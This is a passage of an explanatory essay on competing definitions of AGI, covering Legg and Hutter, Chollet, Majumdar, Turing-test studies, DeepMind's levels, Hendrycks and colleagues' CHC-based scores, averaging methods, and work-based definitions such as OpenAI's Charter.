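I would put it a little less strongly, since they describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and the results do not refute Legg and Hutter's expectation that sensible machines would roughly agree about very capable agents. But nobody has a good account of what makes a machine "natural". The physicist Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that a standard machine can simulate with a short program, but then the choice of standard machine would have to be justified.

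### The score that nobody can calculate

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could work out the score exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But that short program would produce the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. AIXI cannot run on any real computer for the same reason.

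Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be good without being practical. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed set of tests, someone could construct an obviously patterned sequence that passed them. They think researchers should keep the ideal definition of intelligence and look for better tests.

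This is a reasonable defence against the complaint about calculation, but it does not remove the need to choose a reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggest a practical test in which the tester generates random programs, uses them as environments, and takes a weighted average of the agent's rewards. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) called the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can get closer and closer to the true value without reaching it. Anyone who runs such a test must still choose a reference machine, because the environments have to be written in some programming language.

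### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores good moves for a huge number of situations in a video game and responds to each new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data, it could play extremely well, but it would be no better at anything else.

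His real example is OpenAI Five, the team of programs that played Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but a simplified version is

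intelligence ≈ skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over a range of tasks. "Difficulty of generalising" is roughly how far the test differs from anything the system has practised on. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea even more simply, as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the system needed.

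Suppose two systems learn the same new board game, and both end up winning 90% of their matches against the same opponents. The first has practised on 5 million games and the second on ten. Each began with prior knowledge worth another ten games, and the difficulty is the same for both. On Chollet's measure, the first system scores 0.9 ÷ 5,000,010, or about 0.0000002, and the second scores 0.9 ÷ 20, or 0.045. The second system is therefore about 250,000 times as intelligent on this measure, although the two would get the same result on a test of skill.

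Counting games exaggerates the gap, because Chollet's full formula counts only new and relevant information, which grows much more slowly than the number of games when the games are similar. The second system's lead would also shrink if its developers had programmed in the best openings, because this would add to its prior knowledge.

Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learners, since an agent usually earns little reward while it is still learning. Unlike Chollet's, it gives full credit for knowledge that a developer has built in. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is compatible with Chollet's view, because the efficiency he cares about is in the use of information.

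### Learning a job or already knowing it

Chollet's formula raises a harder question about whether learning is all that matters. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly, but the adult can do far more and makes fewer mistakes. Chollet's formula favours the child, as Voss's definition of AGI would. An employer would often prefer the adult, who is closer to what Gubrud meant by AGI.

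*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet might not object, since he says that many definitions may be valid and that he wants one that helps people build better tests. He designed the first ARC benchmark for this purpose, using puzzles that require only the basic grasp of objects, goals, numbers and shapes that people seem to be born with.

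The formula is also hard to apply to current language models. A model that learns a new game from ten examples looks like the efficient learner in the example above, but it has already trained on an enormous amount of text, which may well describe hundreds of similar games. That training counts as prior knowledge in the formula's denominator, and nobody knows how to measure how much of it was relevant. In principle, that amount depends on the lengths of the shortest programs on a fixed reference machine, so Chollet's measure has the same two technical problems as Legg and Hutter's.

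Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter mainly about which tasks to include. They wanted a scale with no human bias. He thinks a measure only makes sense for a stated range of tasks, and he picks those within human experience.

### Is any intelligence general?

Some people go further and deny that general intelligence exists. The mathematical argument for this view relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, the best known of which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These theorems show that all methods of learning or searching do equally well on average across all possible problems.

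For example, there are eight possible sequences of three bits, from 000 to 111. A program reads the first two bits and guesses the third. Whatever it guesses after 00, it is right for one of the sequences 000 and 001 and wrong for the other. The same is true after 01, 10 and 11, so every program gets exactly four of the eight right. A program can do better only if some sequences come up more often than others and it is built on correct assumptions about which ones do.

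The no free lunch theorem rules out an intelligence that excels at every conceivable problem. But it depends on counting all problems equally, and most conceivable problems have no pattern to find. Our world has stable laws of physics, and the problems that arise in it are highly structured. Chollet makes this point, and Legg and Hutter's formula similarly avoids the theorem by giving more weight to simple environments. The theorem shows that any learner needs some bias, but not how wide a range of real tasks a single well-chosen bias can cover.

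Chollet accepts that human intelligence is specialised, and compares it to physical fitness. People who do well at one sport tend to do well at others, and human bodies can do much more than they evolved for, such as climbing mountains and swimming across lakes, but they could not survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They are also very poor at multiplying ten-digit numbers and cannot find their way around in four dimensions. Chollet therefore uses "generality" for human-like breadth and "universality" for competence at any task that could come up in our universe. He thinks only generality is a sensible goal.

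### Gopnik's trade-offs

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, argues on more empirical grounds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Different problems need different abilities, and these can interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but this also makes them bad at long-term planning. She thinks machines face similar limits.

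Her example is good evidence that one mind cannot be at its best in every way at once. It is weaker evidence against AGI as most people define it, because AGI only has to be good enough at both learning and planning, as most adults are. A machine could also switch between settings, or combine one part that learns quickly with another that plans, although this might take a lot of resources.

In the same article, the psychologist Gary Lupyan questions the evidence that people have general intelligence. He thinks IQ tests reflect what a culture values at the time. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but he does not think this makes them more intelligent than adults of the past. If he is right, a machine that copies the abilities of present-day people would be copying abilities specific to their time and place.

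### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became a public quarrel in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta to start his own company, said in an interview that general intelligence does not exist. He repeated his complaint that people call human-level intelligence "general" although it is highly specialised, and pointed out that people are much worse at chess than machines.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the no-free-lunch theorem and agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that the brain is extremely general, because something with its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains which evolved for other purposes had invented chess.

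LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said that this would be horribly inefficient for most problems. He also calculated that a brain could implement only a vanishingly small fraction of possible visual tasks. If the optic nerve is treated as a million fibres that are each on or off, it can carry 2^1,000,000 patterns. A visual task is then a rule that gives a yes or no for each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain with 100 trillion connections, each described by 32 bits, could implement at most 2^(3.2 quadrillion) of them.

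The arithmetic is right, and it shows that brains aren't universal in practice, which Hassabis had already conceded. But it is little evidence of how many useful tasks they can learn, because nearly all of those rules have no pattern. Writing one down would take a table with more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store that table, and nobody would have a use for it.

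Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness. If the test is what a system could learn with unlimited time and memory, then a laptop that tried every possible program in turn would also count as general. A person, unlike that laptop, learns within a lifetime and from a modest amount of experience. Hassabis is right that "general" need not mean "universal", a distinction Chollet had drawn six years earlier. But the definition also has to include efficiency, as LeCun says.

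### Does AGI only exist relative to a set of tasks?

If the verdict always depends on the choice of tasks, perhaps the term AGI means nothing until someone states that choice. Majumdar tries to prove this in *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026). He treats being AGI as a relation between an agent and four things: a family of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time. The agent must meet nine conditions, including succeeding at most tasks from the distribution and using its experience with earlier tasks to do better on new ones. In his view, a forecast that AGI will arrive in a certain year is a category error unless it specifies the tasks and how to score them.

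His basic theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. He proves it with two distributions, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other only a task it does badly. But the chess engine Stockfish would pass a test made up only of chess and fail one made up only of French grammar, and neither tests generality. The theorem doesn't show that an agent could pass under one broad, sensible mixture of tasks and fail under another.

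Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can end an agent's status as AGI, but his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition tolerates failure 5% of the time and an agent fails 1% of the time. Moving 4% of the distribution onto tasks it fails cannot raise its failure rate above 5%, so it still counts as AGI. Only an agent already at the limit is as fragile as he says. A related theorem, about robustness to altered tasks, has a similar gap because its proof works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

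He claims that no program can certify AGI, and that a system therefore can't certify itself or its improved successors. He relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no single procedure can examine any program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour has a given property. But the theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas his agents have fixed budgets. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester could run the agent on them. Nor does anyone need a certifier that works for every possible program, just as engineers can test one bridge thoroughly without a method for determining whether any possible bridge is safe.

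Majumdar is right that anyone making a claim about AGI should specify which tasks it covers, how often they come up, and what resources the system may use. Leike and Hutter had already found a more serious problem with Legg and Hutter's formula, whose weights are in effect a distribution over tasks. The formula is a principled attempt to avoid choosing the tasks, but it still contains a hidden choice that can reverse the ranking.

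One of Majumdar's theorems shows that, for a fixed list of tasks, an agent's lowest possible average over all mixtures equals its performance on its worst task. The more evenly an agent performs, the less the weights matter. The generalist in the worked example earns 0.6 in each of the three environments, so it averages 0.6 in any mixture of them and would always pass a threshold of 0.5, even though Majumdar takes the theorem to mean that no standard can hold for every distribution. Somebody still has to choose the tasks, and most people who try to measure AGI take them from what human minds can do or what people are paid to do.

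## What does AGI mean if the yardstick is human mental abilities?

The best-known way to compare a machine with a human mind is still the Turing test, in which the machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing intended the test to be very broad, with the judge free to ask about nearly anything, from chess to sonnets. Today, researchers who use human abilities as the yardstick mostly list the things a human mind can do and test a machine on each, without requiring it to pass for a person. They then have to decide how to combine the results.

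### The Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific play Turing's game. In each round, a judge chatted with another participant and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. A judge guessing at random would pick the AI system half the time. The table shows how often judges picked it over 1,023 rounds.

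| System | Instructions | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a particular character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (from Meta) | Play a particular character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Convince the judge you are human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Convince the judge you are human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Convince the judge you are human | 21% |

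Models had improved quickly at the Turing test. In an earlier online version of the test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games at best, while people passed in 66%.

Few people treated the 73% as proof of AGI, and the details of the experiment help explain why. GPT-4.5 played a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, left out full stops, usually answered in fewer than five words, and knew little about the world. Without that character, it lost to the real person about two times in three. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most reliable clues to the real person was not knowing something an AI would have known, so to pass as human, a machine would have to hide abilities such as multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly.

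Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems, which is no longer the same thing as intelligence. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, although it only applies a few rules to the judge's words. Some judges thought it was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. However, the researchers deny that GPT-4.5 won only through simple tricks, because it had to seem more human than a real person in the same round. This is a good reply to anyone who says the model did not really pass, but it doesn't show that the model can do what people do outside a five-minute chat, which is what AGI is supposed to be about.

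### DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues drew a similar lesson in 2023 from language models' ability to pass some versions of the Turing test. They wanted to define AGI by what a system can do, with a series of levels instead of one pass mark. Their grid has one column for narrow systems, one for general systems, and a row for each level of performance.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
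|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
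| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Performance at the 90th percentile equals or exceeds that of 90% of skilled people. A general system's level is the minimum standard it meets on most mental tasks, so excellent results on a few tasks do not raise it. The chatbots of 2023 were therefore only "Emerging AGI" overall, though they were "Competent" at a few tasks.

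That label is easy to misread because it contains "AGI". Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions, and they said no public system had reached it. They would put OpenAI's standard, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, two levels higher, at "Exceptional AGI".

This definition leaves out physical tasks, so a machine could be AGI without being able to cook in a stranger's kitchen. But it requires some abilities that people use to manage their own thinking, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system has to show that it can do the tasks, but it doesn't have to be put to work, since a law or a safety concern might prevent that without making it any less able.

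Morris and colleagues also linked these levels to their separate scale of autonomy. They expected people to use an Emerging AGI as a consultant and a Competent AGI as a collaborator. They thought a fully autonomous agent would probably need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence.

The grid gives people a common vocabulary, but nobody can use it to measure a system yet because it does not include a list of tasks. Showing that a system falls short of a level is much easier, since this only requires finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. Morris and colleagues think a system should have to pass a very high percentage of the tasks, but probably not all, since people are not good at everything either.

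Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to treating generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five levels of generality as well, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. This seems like an improvement, because a model that can write, translate and program but cannot handle images fits neither column of the grid very well.

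### The "well-educated adult"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of tasks that the grid lacks. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility is breadth and proficiency is depth, so this definition is also based on generality and performance.

They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence to decide which abilities count. The theory is based on over a century of research in which psychologists gave people many different mental tests and looked at which scores rose and fell together. For example, if people who are good at remembering word lists also tend to be good at remembering stories, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. This technique is called factor analysis.

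CHC theory arranges mental abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze by eye. The middle layer has broad abilities, such as visual processing, and the top has the general factor, *g*. Whether one general factor also explains the scores of AI models is a separate question, about transfer. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow CHC theory to some extent. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, co-authored the definition.

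Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities and weight each at 10% to reward breadth. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. They tested GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
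| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
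| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly work out 9 × 10 × 11 | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain is divided into parts with their own weights. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is made up of deduction (2%), induction, which means discovering a rule from examples (4%), theory of mind (2%), planning (1%) and adapting to feedback (1%). Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know. In one theory of mind question, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation.

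The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, but 12 of those points came from tasks involving images or sound, which GPT-4 could not handle at all in these tests. Among the other tasks, the largest gains were in reasoning and mathematics.

Neither model got any of the 4% for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts. One question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought a campaign there.

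The scoring also gives no credit for outperforming a well-educated adult. A language model can read far faster than any person, but reading speed counts for only 1% of the total. The total therefore measures how much of the range of human abilities a system covers, not how useful or powerful it is.

### Whether notes count as memory

GPT-5's worst result was 0% for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experiences. In the tests, a user might ask about a conversation from the day before, or expect the system to keep following a rule they explained the previous week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the models' lack of long-term memory to amnesia.

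Developers can work around this by feeding a model hundreds of pages at the start of each conversation or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because the system uses a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. They argue that very long inputs are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't be enough for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

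Burnell and colleagues might reach a different verdict because they favour testing a model together with its tools, and a model that keeps good notes and consults them may answer yesterday's question correctly. People use diaries too, but most people would not call a man's memory normal if he had to read his diary to recognise his wife. The better test is probably whether the notes let the system improve at a job over several weeks, as a new employee would.

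In August 2026, the definition's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for models released that year. The 57% describes a model from August 2025, so it doesn't measure the current distance from AGI. When the paper came out in October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

The definition is a set of task descriptions with examples, not an automatic test, so other people can produce their own scores. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as a strength, because graders can use the best tests available at the time. But they accept that different graders may arrive at different totals, and that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 would have scored about 51% if memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, and about 63% if memory storage didn't count at all.

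### Averages and weakest abilities

Suppose a machine scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 90%, which sounds very close to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, is 0% because one of the scores is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues use this case to warn that their total can be misleading. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) goes further and argues that an ordinary average is the wrong way to combine the scores. An average lets a strength in one domain make up for a failure in another, but mental abilities depend on each other. Poor working memory limits reasoning, for instance, and someone who cannot store new memories cannot learn much.

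Fourati uses a family of averages with the formula

M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

where s stands for the score in each domain and p controls how severely the formula punishes low scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. If p keeps falling, the result gets closer and closer to the lowest score.

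For example, a system that scores 90% and 10% in two domains has the same ordinary average, 50%, as one that scores 50% in both. But the first system's geometric mean is 30% and its harmonic mean is 18%, while the second system's are both 50%.

Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%.) The imaginary machine with nine perfect scores and a zero would get a little under 40%.

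Fourati replaces the zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula works for every p. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although strictly it is 0. If he had made that number a million times smaller, the result would have been about 4%. The combined score of 24% is less sensitive to this choice.

A more serious difficulty is that strict averages depend heavily on how one divides the mind into abilities. Older versions of CHC theory treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for the combined ability, the average of its separate scores of 0% and 40%. Its ordinary average would have risen only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean would have jumped from 0% to 54%, with no change in the model.

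Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that its scores are closer than the ordinary average to results on difficult reasoning benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard collection of language tasks. This evidence isn't very convincing, because a puzzle benchmark is as hard as its designers make it, and there is no reason why solving 18% of its puzzles should correspond to having 18% of general intelligence.

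Human cases make it doubtful that a score of zero on one ability should always rule out general intelligence. A blind person would score almost zero on visual processing, but nobody thinks blind people lack general intelligence. Henry Molaison lost most of his ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but his IQ remained above average. However, he needed care for the rest of his life, which supports the view that one missing ability can be disabling even when the others are intact.

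Fourati is right that an average of 90% can hide a disastrous weakness. But his formula treats all ten domains alike, even though how much a weakness matters depends on which ability is missing and what the system is for. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total, which seems wiser than looking for a better average.

### The jagged profile

Researchers call a set of scores like GPT-5's a jagged profile, meaning superhuman results in some areas and failures in others that people find easy. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that people's abilities are uneven too, so it compares a model with the average of a large group of people. It defines a model as jagged if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern.

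They suggest measuring this with a "jaggedness index". For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of people's scores, which measures how widely those scores are spread. The result shows how far above or below the average person the model is, in units that are comparable across tasks. Results above 3 count as 3, and those below −3 as −3, so that one extraordinary ability doesn't dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of the model's results across all the tasks.

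In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on a mathematics competition. The human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model was 1.99 standard deviations above average. On a set of visual puzzles, it was 1.02 standard deviations below average. These two results give a jaggedness index of 1.5. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both and had an index of 0.91, mainly because it did much better on the puzzles.

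Morris and colleagues call the example illustrative, acknowledging that two tasks are far too few for any conclusion about Gemini. The example also compares Gemini with different kinds of people on each task, because those who took the mathematics competition were unusually good at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would presumably have reached the limit of 3 in mathematics, giving it an index of about 2.

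A low index is not necessarily good either, because a machine that was equally bad at everything would score 0, the same as one that was equally good at everything. Morris and colleagues therefore want to report the index together with the level of general ability, which they now describe as a "floor" from which the strengths rise. The level is not enough on its own, since a model could match humans on average and still be very unlike them.

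They expect AI to remain jagged but admit that this could be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced AGI might teach itself whatever it was bad at.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues, who also worked at Google DeepMind, avoid a total altogether. They divide the mind into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which includes speech, text and movement
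- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

This framework and the earlier definition by Hendrycks and colleagues both happen to have ten parts, but the parts are quite different. There is evidently more than one sensible way to divide up the human mind. Only the earlier definition makes mathematics a separate domain. Social cognition is a full faculty in this framework, whereas the earlier definition spreads social skills across several domains, with 2% for theory of mind. Burnell and colleagues also leave out speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, though they want testers to measure it separately.

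To build a profile, testers would give the same tasks to the machine and a large sample of adults, then calculate the percentage of adults it outperforms on each faculty. A machine below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary tasks. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match nearly anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

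They criticise earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for not covering all of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people. The second criticism is fair, because the earlier paper gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but none for well-educated adults on the same tests.

However, their own framework had no results when they published it in March 2026, and the profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems. Good tests were missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many existing tests were public, so the answers might have been in models' training data. Google announced a competition on its website Kaggle to build the missing tests.

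### Whether human tests work on machines

Even a perfect set of human tests might not measure the same thing in a machine. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to. A psychologist may ask someone to repeat a list of digits backwards because people who do this well also tend to be good at following complicated instructions. A simple computer program can reverse a million digits perfectly but cannot follow any instructions in English, so its success on the test is not a sign of broader ability.

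The same worry applies to language models, though they are a less extreme case. Abilities that factor analysis shows go together in human brains may not go together in a neural network. A model's training data may also include thousands of similar questions.

Several of these researchers raise the problem themselves. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers must first show that psychological tests are suitable for computers, since many may not be valid for them. In their 2026 paper, they add that nobody has yet done the research needed to show that models that score well on mental tests also do well on practical tasks. They also worry that human categories will make researchers overlook abilities that people do not have.

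Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing many narrow abilities directly, so they rely less on one task as a sign of the others. They also treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and advise testers to rephrase questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. Burnell and colleagues would keep the questions secret, use several formats for each faculty, and have an independent group check the results. They still consider it essential to test a system on whole jobs in realistic conditions before anyone deploys it.

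These precautions deal with memorised answers better than with the deeper problem. A model that does well on secret, varied reasoning questions can probably reason about questions of that kind. Testers have to find out separately whether it can also run a project for a month, because they can't assume that these abilities go together as they do in people.

### Which humans?

"Human level" also depends on which humans take the tests. Burnell and colleagues chose adults who had finished secondary school because many real situations require abilities that people develop fully only as adults and often through schooling. This leaves out children and many adults, particularly in poorer countries. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are specific to English and to certain cultures. A question about the American civil rights movement is a better test of an educated American than of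 an educated person in Vietnam.

They explain that a score of 100% represents a "well-educated adult" who has mastered every domain they test, not just someone with a college degree. Many graduates would fall short because they have forgotten their calculus, can't keep a beat, or would struggle to list the aims of the Congress of Vienna, but it would be odd to conclude that they lack general intelligence.

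A similar problem affects the apparently modest standard of beating the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, a person's chance of being above the median on all ten would be one half multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. The real proportion is higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it is surely well under half. A machine that met this standard would therefore have a more complete set of abilities than a typical adult.

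The natural defence is that people can specialise and ask each other for help, while a single AI system is supposed to handle whatever anyone gives it. That is a good reason to want such a machine, but by that standard AGI needs broader abilities than a person has.

The choice of comparison group matters most for skills that only a minority have, such as programming. If 5% of adults can program, a machine that is worse than 90% of programmers is better than more than 95% of all adults. The 2023 grid avoids this problem by comparing machines only with skilled people. In the 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues allow either comparison, since data on average adults may be easier to get, but they favour experts where safety or economic effects are at stake. An employer deciding whether a machine can replace a programmer would learn almost nothing from the fact that it programs better than the average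 adult.

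## What does AGI mean if the yardstick is paid work?

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which a machine would pass by doing the jobs that people do for pay. Researchers could then measure progress toward human-level AI as the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

The test is demanding because so many jobs need a body. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats the employment test as harder than two other practical tests. In one, a robot makes a cup of coffee in a house it has never seen. In the other, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes like any other student and earns a degree.

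Nilsson argued that researchers should pass his test with a single system that people could teach, much as they train a new employee, rather than with a separate program for every job.

### OpenAI's definition

The best-known definition based on paid work is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but nearly all of its key terms need interpreting.

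It is unclear how much supervision "highly autonomous" allows. A system might work alone for a day and still need a person to check the result before anyone uses it.

"Systems" is plural, so a company could perhaps satisfy the definition with thousands of narrow programs, each better than people at one job. Together they would transform the economy, but none would have the breadth that "general" suggests.

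"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. Morris and colleagues took it to mean roughly the top 1% of skilled adults, but a system that beats the average accountant arguably outperforms humans too. The phrase also leaves out price. A machine that translates slightly worse than a professional could take over much of the market if it cost a thousandth as much, and a slightly better one might find no customers if it cost more than the professional. Surveys of AI researchers often use the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead, which requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers.

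"Economically valuable work" seems to include a nanny's childcare but exclude the same care given by a parent. The work that counts also changes over time. Most people in 1800 worked in farming, and machines such as combine harvesters now outperform people at most of what those farmers did, but nobody considers these machines close to AGI. The definition therefore needs a date, which the Charter doesn't give.

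OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less emphasis on a future AGI than the Charter did.

### How much work is "most"?

Imagine an economy with four kinds of work.

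| Kind of work | Share of workers | Share of wages | Needs a body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional computer work | 25% | 40% | No |
| Clerical work | 20% | 15% | No |
| In-person service | 20% | 15% | Yes |
| Manual work | 35% | 30% | Yes |

Suppose an AI outperforms people at all professional and clerical work but can't do anything that needs a body. Professional and clerical jobs employ 45% of workers and pay 55% of wages. The AI therefore outperforms people at most work if we measure work by wages, but not if we measure it by the number of workers. If we count only non-physical work, the AI outperforms people at all of it.

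If economic value is measured by wages, an AI could stop counting as AGI without losing any abilities. A cheap AI that competes for computer and clerical work will probably lower pay for those jobs. If their pay fell by a fifth while other wages stayed the same, their share of all wages would drop from 55% to just over 49%, and the AI would no longer qualify as AGI. It is therefore probably better to use wages from a year before the AI arrived.

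### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, a very large contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that OpenAI did not want to change its focus by building a product, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

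Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its mission of making AGI benefit everyone would have been awkward to pursue if one company already had the rights to AGI. OpenAI later explained on its website that its own board would determine when the company had attained AGI.

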